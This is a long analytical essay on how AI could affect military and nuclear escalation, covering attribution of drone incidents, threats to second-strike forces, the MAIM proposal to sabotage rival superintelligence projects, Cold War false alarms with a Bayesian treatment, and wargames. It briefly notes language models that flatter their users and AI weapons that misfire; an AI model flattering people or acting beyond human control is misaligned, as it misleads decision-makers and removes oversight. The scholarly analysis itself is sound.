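In other respects the military case is safer than the trading one. Trading programs could buy and sell without human approval, whereas most weapons still need a human order. Ships and aircraft also take minutes or hours to respond, while a trading program takes milliseconds. A runaway loop requires both sides to give their machines authority to act, which is the condition least likely to be met. Horowitz points out that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that armed forces want full control of their weapons. The exceptions will probably come where people can't react fast enough, as in cyber defence or a fight between drone swarms. Software that only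 recommends actions can also form a loop, but the loop runs only as fast as people approve the recommendations.

### An order, an accident or a hacker?

Suppose a patrol drone from state A rams a ship from state B. A's leaders may have ordered it, a local officer may have acted without permission, the software may have failed, or a hacker may have taken control. B sees only the collision. If B wrongly assumes that A's leaders ordered it and retaliates, A sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. Sisson adds in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the retaliation may bring in more AI systems, which can also fail.

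AI makes such incidents harder to clear up. Even A's own engineers may be unable to explain what their software did, so A may have no way to prove its innocence. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that unfamiliar data can produce results that look like enemy deception even when there was none.

Doubt about who ordered an act can also give both governments a way to avoid escalation, since A can call it a malfunction and B can choose to accept that. But a deliberate attacker would offer the same excuse, so B is more likely to accept it for a rammed ship than for a destroyed early-warning radar. In a reply to Sisson, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao proposes that crisis hotlines include technical means of telling a failure from a hostile act.

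### Fear for second-strike forces

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive a first strike by hiding. AI might find them by combining satellite pictures, sonar, intercepted signals and drone video. Their owner would then have reason to put them on higher alert or use them early. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) compares the method to American car insurers' phone apps, which collect enough data to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Bracken expects the next 15 years to be more dangerous, partly because of such tracking.

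But those drivers install the app themselves to get a discount, while a submarine's crew tries to stay hidden. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. They said missile trucks can hide in tunnels or under netting, among cheap decoys. An attacker would have no rehearsal and would need to find nearly all the submarines and trucks at once, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Horowitz adds that knowing where a truck is now isn't enough, since it may move before a weapon arrives.

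Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has always been the real obstacle. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI does most of the engineering and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, the leading state could put tens of thousands of them in orbit. It could also afford radar satellites that spot submarines' wakes and underwater drones that follow the submarines. Pimpale thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s.

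His estimate is based on the financial accounts of two rocket companies, where research takes 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%, most of it desk work that AI could do. But materials, factories and launches would still cost money, and a rival would see the satellites going up. The argument is strongest if the AI lead is so large that the rival can see the danger but can't afford to respond.

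Analysts also disagree about the value of finding most of the weapons but not all, which is in effect a disagreement about the size of h. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves almost nothing, because the rest can still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

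AI could cause escalation even if it doesn't work. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn (2018), in the RAND report *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, concluded that AI's effect depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can do. A state that wrongly fears AI has put its missiles at risk may drive its launchers faster, cut radio contact with its forces or let lower-ranking officers fire. Winter-Levy expects such measures to preserve deterrence but make accidents more likely. That would leave h low and raise P.

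### Abilities that nobody can count

Satellite photographs helped to end the missile-gap scare in 1961 by showing how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors later measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. AI has no equivalent physical measurement, and photographs can't show how well a model interprets sonar data.

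Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who also replied to Sisson, points out that outsiders can't easily tell military software from civilian software, or a drone with AI from one without. An inspection thorough enough to tell the difference might expose secrets that a spy would want.

Secrecy can make a state fear a rival too much, as in the security dilemma, or too little. If one side suddenly gets much better at analysing data it already collects, the other sees nothing new and takes no countermeasures. Winter-Levy thinks this could give the first side a temporary opportunity to attack.

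These two dangers are hard to combine, because a rival can't fear an ability it doesn't know about. A hidden ability can cause escalation only if the rival suspects it, perhaps because of a leak or a boast, or if its owner trusts it too much. Overconfidence is a particular risk with secret systems because few outsiders get the chance to find their faults.

### Deceiving the other side's AI

False data would do the most harm in an early-warning system. Horowitz considers such systems vulnerable, partly because designers lack a dataset of real nuclear attacks and must train the systems on simulated ones. The worst result would be a false warning of attack. But a nuclear power has little reason to trigger a false warning on purpose, because the missiles launched in response would hit its own cities.

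An unintended false warning is more plausible. One side might blind the other's sensors to protect a conventional operation, and the other might conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. A third party could also interfere. The flash crash is a small parallel. American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which misled other traders.

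Geist is more hopeful about deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" that helps states hide, so that no attacker can trust its picture of the enemy's forces. For example, Winter-Levy writes that a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and that a state can add odd disturbances to its missile tests to spoil the data that rivals' software learns from. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system's output if it appeared to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon.

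The hopeful and the worrying views can both be right, because they concern different decisions. Doubt discourages a leader who is considering a first strike, but it is much less helpful to one who has a few minutes to decide whether a warning of incoming missiles is real.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extend deterrence from armies and their weapons to the development of AI itself. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former head of Google and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) They argue that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expects this has little reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI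 Malfunction, or MAIM, and believe that it already exists.

The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies watch the developers.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit data centres or power plants.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

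Hendrycks and colleagues consider large data centres almost impossible to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. The researchers want states to agree not to try to protect data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

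One objection is that a rival must detect a dangerous project before it succeeds, and the decisive progress may be in ideas, which are harder to see than buildings. Pimpale warns that sabotage works only early, because after a certain point the leader has already trained its most capable systems. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the office messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most of them. They add that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies, though they call the idea of AI inspectors speculative. Fujimoto and Benz, who treat MAIM as a prominent example of AI arms control, find that current methods of examining a model's inner workings don't yield evidence that all experts would accept.

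It is also unclear what would provoke sabotage. The same data centre can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans, but a company that automates a little more of its research each month never crosses an obvious threshold. They propose that rivals openly discuss how sabotage would escalate, to avoid misreadings, and use inspections to separate destabilising projects from everyday services, but this leaves the triggers for sabotage less clear than the sabotage that would follow.

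Covert sabotage also works poorly as a deterrent. Training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it hides an attack. But sabotage doesn't deter a state that never learns of it, and a state whose training run fails by chance may blame its rival.

The most serious objection is that MAIM could lead to preventive war. A state can keep the peace under mutual assured destruction by waiting, because it can retaliate later, but under MAIM it may have to attack a project that has harmed nobody yet, based on uncertain intelligence. Pimpale expects that direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start wars. Katzke and Futerman see this risk as a reason not to race for superintelligence at all.

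Hendrycks and colleagues reply that cyberattacks should make missile strikes unnecessary, and that building data centres in remote places would keep cities out of danger. They also think the alternatives are worse, because states would break a moratorium that wasn't backed by a threat of force, and a national project to build superintelligence would invite the same attacks. This defence depends on cyberattacks being enough to stop a project. If the developer has backups and repairs the damage within weeks, the rival must soon decide again whether to attack, with missiles as the next step. MAIM might well slow a race, but it would also increase the risk of escalation.

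### How AI could make a crisis safer

The warning-system model also gives a reason for optimism, because better technology can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. States must trade one error against the other only while the technology stays the same. Horowitz argues that recognizing a launch faster could give leaders back some of the time that faster missiles take away, so they could think more carefully. Existing crews are also an imperfect standard for comparison, since people make mistakes when they are tired or badly trained.

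The benefit depends on operators trusting the system about as much as it deserves. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly disbelieved a computer warning of an American attack. A successor with too much faith in AI might believe a similar false warning. Too little trust is also dangerous, because officers may ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz expects overconfidence first, then excessive distrust, and only later a sensible level of trust. If he is right, the early years of each new use will be the most dangerous.

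Drones could calm a crisis because a government that loses one has no pilot to avenge. But both sides may send drones where they wouldn't risk a pilot, and shoot down each other's drones more readily. If a drone incident is one-fifth as likely to escalate as an incident with a pilot but happens ten times as often, the total risk doubles. Drones therefore reduce the total risk only if they don't increase the number of incidents too much.

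Uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons involve a similar tradeoff. They could stay at sea or in the air for months, which might give a small nuclear power a more secure second-strike capability and less reason to fire early. But no crew would be aboard to correct an error. Russia has announced such a weapon, the Poseidon underwater drone. The American general in charge of nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew in the new B-21.

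Horowitz thinks that which of these effects is stronger will depend largely on how confident a state is in its second-strike forces. A confident state has little reason to automate anything that could start a nuclear war, while one that feels vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. American behaviour fits this prediction so far. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gives AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning and intelligence analysis, though it is still working on AI to protect nuclear command and control from hackers.

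## False alarms and close calls in the Cold War

Much of the theory depends on how often warning systems err and how people react in fear when they do. The Cold War provides the longest record of both. None of its machines used AI in the modern sense, but by 1980 American and Soviet officers relied on computers for the first warning of an attack and had minutes to decide whether to believe it. Computers played no part in two earlier cases, from 1962, so these give a rough idea of the trouble that nuclear rivals can cause each other without them.

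### Two errors on one day in 1962

Early on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. He had to steer by the stars that far north, and the northern lights helped to put him off course, as Jalopnik recounts. He strayed over eastern Siberia for more than an hour. Soviet fighters took off with orders to shoot him down, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, and American fighters took off to protect him. Because of the crisis, ground crews had just replaced the American fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear-tipped ones.

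Maultsby realised how far off course he was when he picked up balalaika music on the radio. He turned east, ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska. The next day Khrushchev pointed out to President Kennedy that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. An hour was long enough for the two governments to clear up the error, but they had no direct hotline until 1963.

That same night, American ships and aircraft forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was on board. His 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, describes compartments at 50°C, fainting sailors, unreliable radio contact with Moscow and days of explosions from grenades that the Americans dropped as signals to surface. When B-59 came up, planes flew 20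 to 30 metres overhead, blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired cannon past the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could use his conventional weapons without further orders if he was attacked, and he had seconds to judge whether this was an attack.

Witnesses disagree about what Arkhipov did. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group at George Washington University, has collected their accounts. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said that Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but couldn't get down the stairway because a signalling officer was in the way. Arkhipov then saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The radio officer Vadim Orlov, in an account published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), said that Savitsky lost his temper before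 the submarine surfaced, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to come up. In his own talk, Arkhipov avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo and his part in events. He said that the captain blinked until he could see again, and then realised that the planes were missing on purpose.

The U-2 flight could have led to accidental escalation, and the American signals to B-59 to inadvertent escalation.

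### The test attack and the faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from a test scenario. NORAD's investigators tried for four months to recreate the failure and could not, and its commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular account that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer.

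On November 9, 1979, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected none. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers elsewhere noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong and ruled out an attack within six minutes (the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight). Defence Secretary Harold Brown gave President Jimmy Carter a reassuring account, which survives with White House aide Odom's memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

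The next failure began with a safeguard. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In mid-1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the morning of 3 June from documents that don't always agree:

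- 2:25: The display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200.
- 2:27: Strategic Air Command orders its alert crews to start their engines.
- 2:28: NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything.
- 2:31: Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- 2:37: The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. Soon afterwards it shows 220 land-based ones, all of which have supposedly already landed.
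- 2:49: The Pentagon's duty officer calls a "threat assessment conference", one level below the conference that brings in the president.
- 2:51: The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- 2:57: The conference ends.

NORAD could not see the error because its own screen received the data by another route. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, found that every command post nevertheless recognized the alarm as false within minutes. The sensors had reported no attack, and the numbers on the screens followed no pattern and differed from post to post. The senators concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war.

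Podvig finds it harder to explain why people who knew the data were false called a higher-level conference 24 minutes after the first display. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce the fault, the false missiles reappeared and bomber crews started their engines again. Strategic Air Command kept that alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended. Its duty officer was following a rule to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. The command told him only afterwards that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's data with the sensors.

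The GAO, Congress's audit office, was more worried than the senators. It testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two views differ partly over what counts as close. Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, and many more steps remained before an attack. But if Soviet intelligence had seen bombers start their engines during a crisis, the Soviet Union might have put its own forces on alert.

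### Petrov's five missiles

The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from faults in computers or communication lines, so officers could check the warnings against the sensors, which were working correctly. On 26 September 1983 the error began with the sensors, when Soviet satellites picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds and the computer classified it as an American missile launch, then as four more. The National Park Service page *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, so relations with Washington were very poor.

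Lieutenant Colonel Petrov, the duty officer, had only minutes to decide. He had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and no radar had confirmed the five missiles reported. He reported a false alarm, though he was not sure it was one.

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov with single-handedly stopping a retaliatory launch, which probably overstates his role. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where at least three more levels would have assessed it. Soviet plans also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil before retaliating. Petrov's action was still valuable because it made the error less likely to spread.

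American radar had made a similar mistake on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the West Coast mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for an incoming missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a White House aide, at four in the morning. The radar had reported "with high confidence" a missile that would land off Oregon, according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

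Petrov relied on his idea of what an attack should look like because he had little else to go on. That approach works well for catching absurd errors, but badly against an opponent who starts with a small strike or software whose mistakes resemble the attacks in its training data.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 274 years. The warning system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on only one quiet day in 1,000. Over 10 million such days there would be:

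- 100 attacks, of which the system catches 99
- about 10,000 false alarms on the other days.

So 99 of roughly 10,099 alarms are real, or about 1%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm).

The real American system gave more false alarms than this. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America from January 1979 to June 1980, about one every four days. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, or one every 137 days. None was an attack, although one followed a real Soviet training launch. The table shows what an alarm would mean at each false-alarm rate if the system still caught 99% of attacks.

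| Chance of attack on a given day | Alarm is real, with a false alarm every 1,000 days | Alarm is real, with a false alarm every 137 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (quiet times) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (serious tension) | 50% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 (acute crisis) | 91% | 58% |

The daily chances are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The same signal from the same machine deserves little belief in a quiet month but a great deal in an acute crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that low tension made officers sceptical of the 1979 alarm from the start.

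A second sensor can make a false alarm much easier to recognize. Suppose radar had a 95% chance of detecting a real attack by now, but it shows nothing. In quiet times, the chance that the alarm is real falls from 1% to 0.05%. In the acute crisis, it falls from 91% to 33%, which is still dangerously high. This calculation assumes that the radar and the satellite fail independently. An AI system that merges all the sensors into one assessment might be more accurate on average but still remove the comparison between sensors that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980.

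A crisis also produces more false alarms, because forces move, aircraft stray and each side interferes with the other's sensors. If the false alarm rate rises tenfold, to one every 100 days, an alarm in the acute crisis has a 50% chance of being real. An officer who still assumes the peacetime rate would put that chance at 91%.

If AI cut false alarms to one every 10,000 days, 91% of alarms in quiet times would still be false. But an officer might see a false alarm only once every 27 years, and so would have little practice at doubting alarms.

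### Operation RYAN and the reports that rivals want

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to compute a starting estimate of how likely a Western nuclear attack was. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced Operation RYAN, whose name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Intelligence officers abroad had to watch for signs that the West was preparing an attack, such as lights burning late in ministries or unusual drives to collect blood. A later list that survives in East German files has 292 indicators.

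According to a 1990 review by the US president's intelligence advisory board, a Soviet computer model gauged the danger of an American attack by calculating Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. It used about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data. The KGB considered 60% safe and 40% critical, and by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45%. Analysts had built the model on the premise that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead. A low score therefore measured Soviet weakness and, despite its apparent precision, gave very little information about American plans.

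The reports from abroad had a different fault. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation. Ten reports from officers following the same instruction are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. *PLA Daily* warned in 2026 about language models that flatter their users, and such models could reproduce this fault much faster.

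The rivalry also shaped how Americans read Soviet messages. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign and worried that it could affect NATO's decision on new missiles the following month. He may have been partly right, since the Soviet news agency soon made the same point publicly, but the letter also described a real failure. The official U.S. reply called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a State Department adviser considered gratuitously insulting, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

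Both sides also hid their errors. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown promised Carter brutal honesty inside the government and as little publicity as possible outside it, partly to keep the Soviets from doubting American control. The Soviet submarine commanders left the B-59 incident out of their report to Moscow and tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years.

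### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. In the alarming account of the exercise, Soviet leaders feared it was cover for a real attack. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that, according to American intelligence records, Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were loaded with nuclear bombs and on 24-hour alert. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert in response, which may have prevented escalation.

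The historian Simon Miles disputes most of this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on archives from the former Warsaw Pact. He argues that Soviet-bloc intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise, that the military response was limited, and that RYAN was still taking shape in 1983 and far from a working alarm. He finds no sign that Soviet leaders expected an imminent attack. Much of the alarming story also comes from Gordievsky, who saw the instructions sent to London but not the discussions in Moscow.

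Miles's argument is strong on what Soviet leaders believed, although key Soviet military files remain closed. It is less effective against the evidence of the aircraft alert, because commanders can load bombs as a precaution without anyone in the Politburo expecting war. On present evidence, Able Archer is a reasonable example of one side's exercise causing the other to raise its readiness, but it offers only weak evidence that nuclear war nearly happened.

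### What Perimeter automated

Soviet planners also feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. Perimeter, which they developed in the 1980s, was meant to make retaliation possible anyway. It had several stages:

1. In a crisis, the leadership would activate the system.
2. Sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether it still had contact with the political and military leaders.
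3. If there had been explosions and contact was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special command rockets.
4. The rockets would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

Perimeter automated much of the checking and the transmission of launch orders but left the last decision to the officers in the bunker. Soviet designers considered and rejected a fully automatic version, according to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. The National Security Archive reports that the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair was still uneasy about a system that relied on so much automation and so few people to order a launch.

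Perimeter may also have had a stabilising effect, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his own death can wait when a warning is doubtful. The automation takes effect only after explosions, so a false satellite alarm alone could not trigger it. It is less clear how much protection the officers provided. Cut off from everyone, with every condition on the list apparently met, they would have had little basis for refusing to launch. The June 1980 alarms suggest that a checklist can strongly influence even people who doubt the data.

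### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that operators neither expect nor see, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact. NORAD's message full of zeros is a good example. The computer system behind it had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

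Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous things thousands of times with few accidents. They credited overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first and junior people who were allowed to act. On a carrier, even a low-ranking sailor can stop a landing. Brown's account of the 1979 false alarm fits this view, since independent sensors and sensible officers caught the error within minutes.

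Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many more near misses than the forces' good reputation suggested. On 28 October 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. Radars that should have checked the report were not operating, and NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded. In 1979, test data also set off a false alarm.

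Sagan argues that organisations learn badly from such events because officials protect themselves by blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician. Rivalry makes this easier by giving officials a respectable reason for secrecy.

NORAD learned from its false alarms. It built a separate test site for $16 million, changed the format of the line-check message and added a screen showing what it sent to others. Blair found that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alerts. But the GAO testified in 1985 that the general state of the warning system was similar to four years earlier.

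The dispute is hard to settle because both sides can cite the same near miss as evidence, one because the error happened and the other because somebody caught it. Similar errors recurred, which is stronger evidence and favours Sagan. The optimistic theory also depends on people learning from practice. Carrier crews land aircraft every day and soon find out when they have done it badly, but no warning officer has ever handled a real nuclear attack.

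### How far the comparison with AI goes

There are only five main cases here: the U-2 flight, the submarine B-59, the test attack mistaken for a real one, the faulty computer chip and the false satellite warning that Petrov received. None led to war, but this is weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if each had carried a 45% chance of war, the chance of getting through all five would have been about 5%, so a risk that high can't be ruled out at the usual 5% threshold. The sample also has survivor bias, because historians can study these alarms only in a world where none of them ended in nuclear war. But it overstates how dangerous a typical alarm was, because people remember the frightening ones and forget the thousands that officers dismissed as routine.

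The archives are incomplete too. Russia has not released its files on the submarines' mission. The air force's file on Maultsby's flight was still top secret when the National Security Archive (2008) published the journalist Michael Dobbs's findings about that flight. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report from June of that year, became public only in January 2025.

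Modern software may also fail in ways that are harder to recognize. Officers doubted the faulty chip's output because it was nonsense, such as a report that 220 missiles had already landed when nobody had noticed any impacts. Podvig asks what would have happened if the officers had seen a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped if NORAD didn't know how the system had reached its conclusion either. Engineers can now test a warning system on millions of simulated false alarms before anyone relies on it, whereas NORAD in 1979 was testing software on the live system. But nobody at NORAD had anticipated a message full of twos, and engineers can still simulate only the false alarms they think of.

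## Wargames and survey experiments with people

Researchers can't experiment with AI in real military crises, but they can put people into an invented crisis, change one fact about the AI systems involved, and see whether people's decisions change. In a wargame, players make decisions for a country over several moves. In a survey experiment, people read a randomly assigned version of a short scenario and answer questions about it. If the versions differ in only one detail, that detail is the likely cause of any large difference in the answers.

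### One game at machine speed

Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues at RAND wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions. They describe their game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players ran the forces of China, the United States and American allies in a future where China dominated East Asia and every side had autonomous weapons. They could also choose how much autonomy to allow those weapons. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan gives the moves in order:

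1. China announces that it will impose its will on the region. The United States hacks a Chinese aircraft carrier to cut it off from China's central AI adviser, with little effect because the carrier isn't very modern.
2. Japan and the United States hold exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China just watches.
3. China's AI sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans can't see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
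4. China begins unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks.
5. Japan and the United States send forces to hunt the submarines. China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sink a Chinese submarine with people aboard. These are the first deaths.
6. China fires missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which take casualties and withdraw. China declares victory.

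The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next. Wong recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

Wong and colleagues concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In this sequence, though, misreading seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. The one-ship blockade made sense to China's AI, but nobody on the other side understood it. China may also have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was fairly safe, yet those attacks led to the sinking of the submarine.

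Wong and colleagues think escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, which is roughly how the Americans and Japanese played. China left many decisions to AI while people crewed its ships and submarines, so its machines could start a fight quickly and its losses were human. But the cautious American and Japanese side did worse. It kept reacting while China chose when to escalate, and in the end its fleets withdrew. A real commander who drew that lesson would have a reason to hand more decisions to machines, but only because there was an opponent.

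All of this evidence comes from one game. No second group played the same crisis without AI, so the players might have gone to war even if their ships had not used it.

### An AI weapon that misfires

Jacquelyn Schneider directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, and runs the same game many times with random changes. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) lists players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. The Hoover Institution (2023) gave them a scenario set in 2026. In April, an unusually large group of Chinese bombers enters Taiwan's air defence zone, and in May the United States announces new missiles for the island.

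*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 experts, working in 48 teams, with language models in a wargame. Each team advised the American president on how a carrier group should deal with a crowd of small Chinese militia boats and how much autonomy to give a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The team then planned its response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

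China's attitude changed what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. One worrying possibility is that people give a weapon the same freedom regardless of how good it is. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 24 teams in each group, the usual test would not find a statistically significant difference even if 12 teams in one group (50%) and 18 in the other (75%) chose the same option.

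After about 300 people had played, Schneider told the Hoover Institution that players generally didn't trust the AI. Nobody wanted to do without machines altogether, but players preferred some human oversight even if it made the system less effective.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a wargame in autumn 2025 in which Keating's team played advisers to China's president. In the game, the Chinese navy wanted to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of all its ships in the area. The hub had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group kept a human in the loop, however bad the crisis became, but the hub still malfunctioned and killed Americans.

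The game's script included the malfunction, so the game is good evidence that people ask for human control, but it can't show whether human control would have prevented the accident.

An earlier Hoover series, with 580 players in about 115 teams, dealt with hacking and nuclear command and control. Schneider says that the danger of escalation came from the false confidence that hacking could give, and that hacking did not create uncertainty and fear.

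### When the rival's AI is a mystery

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, tested what happens when a government doesn't know how much its rival relies on AI. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years of national security experience played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. Purple's moves followed a fixed script. Some players had an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI, while the others knew that Purple had AI but not how much it mattered to Purple's decisions.

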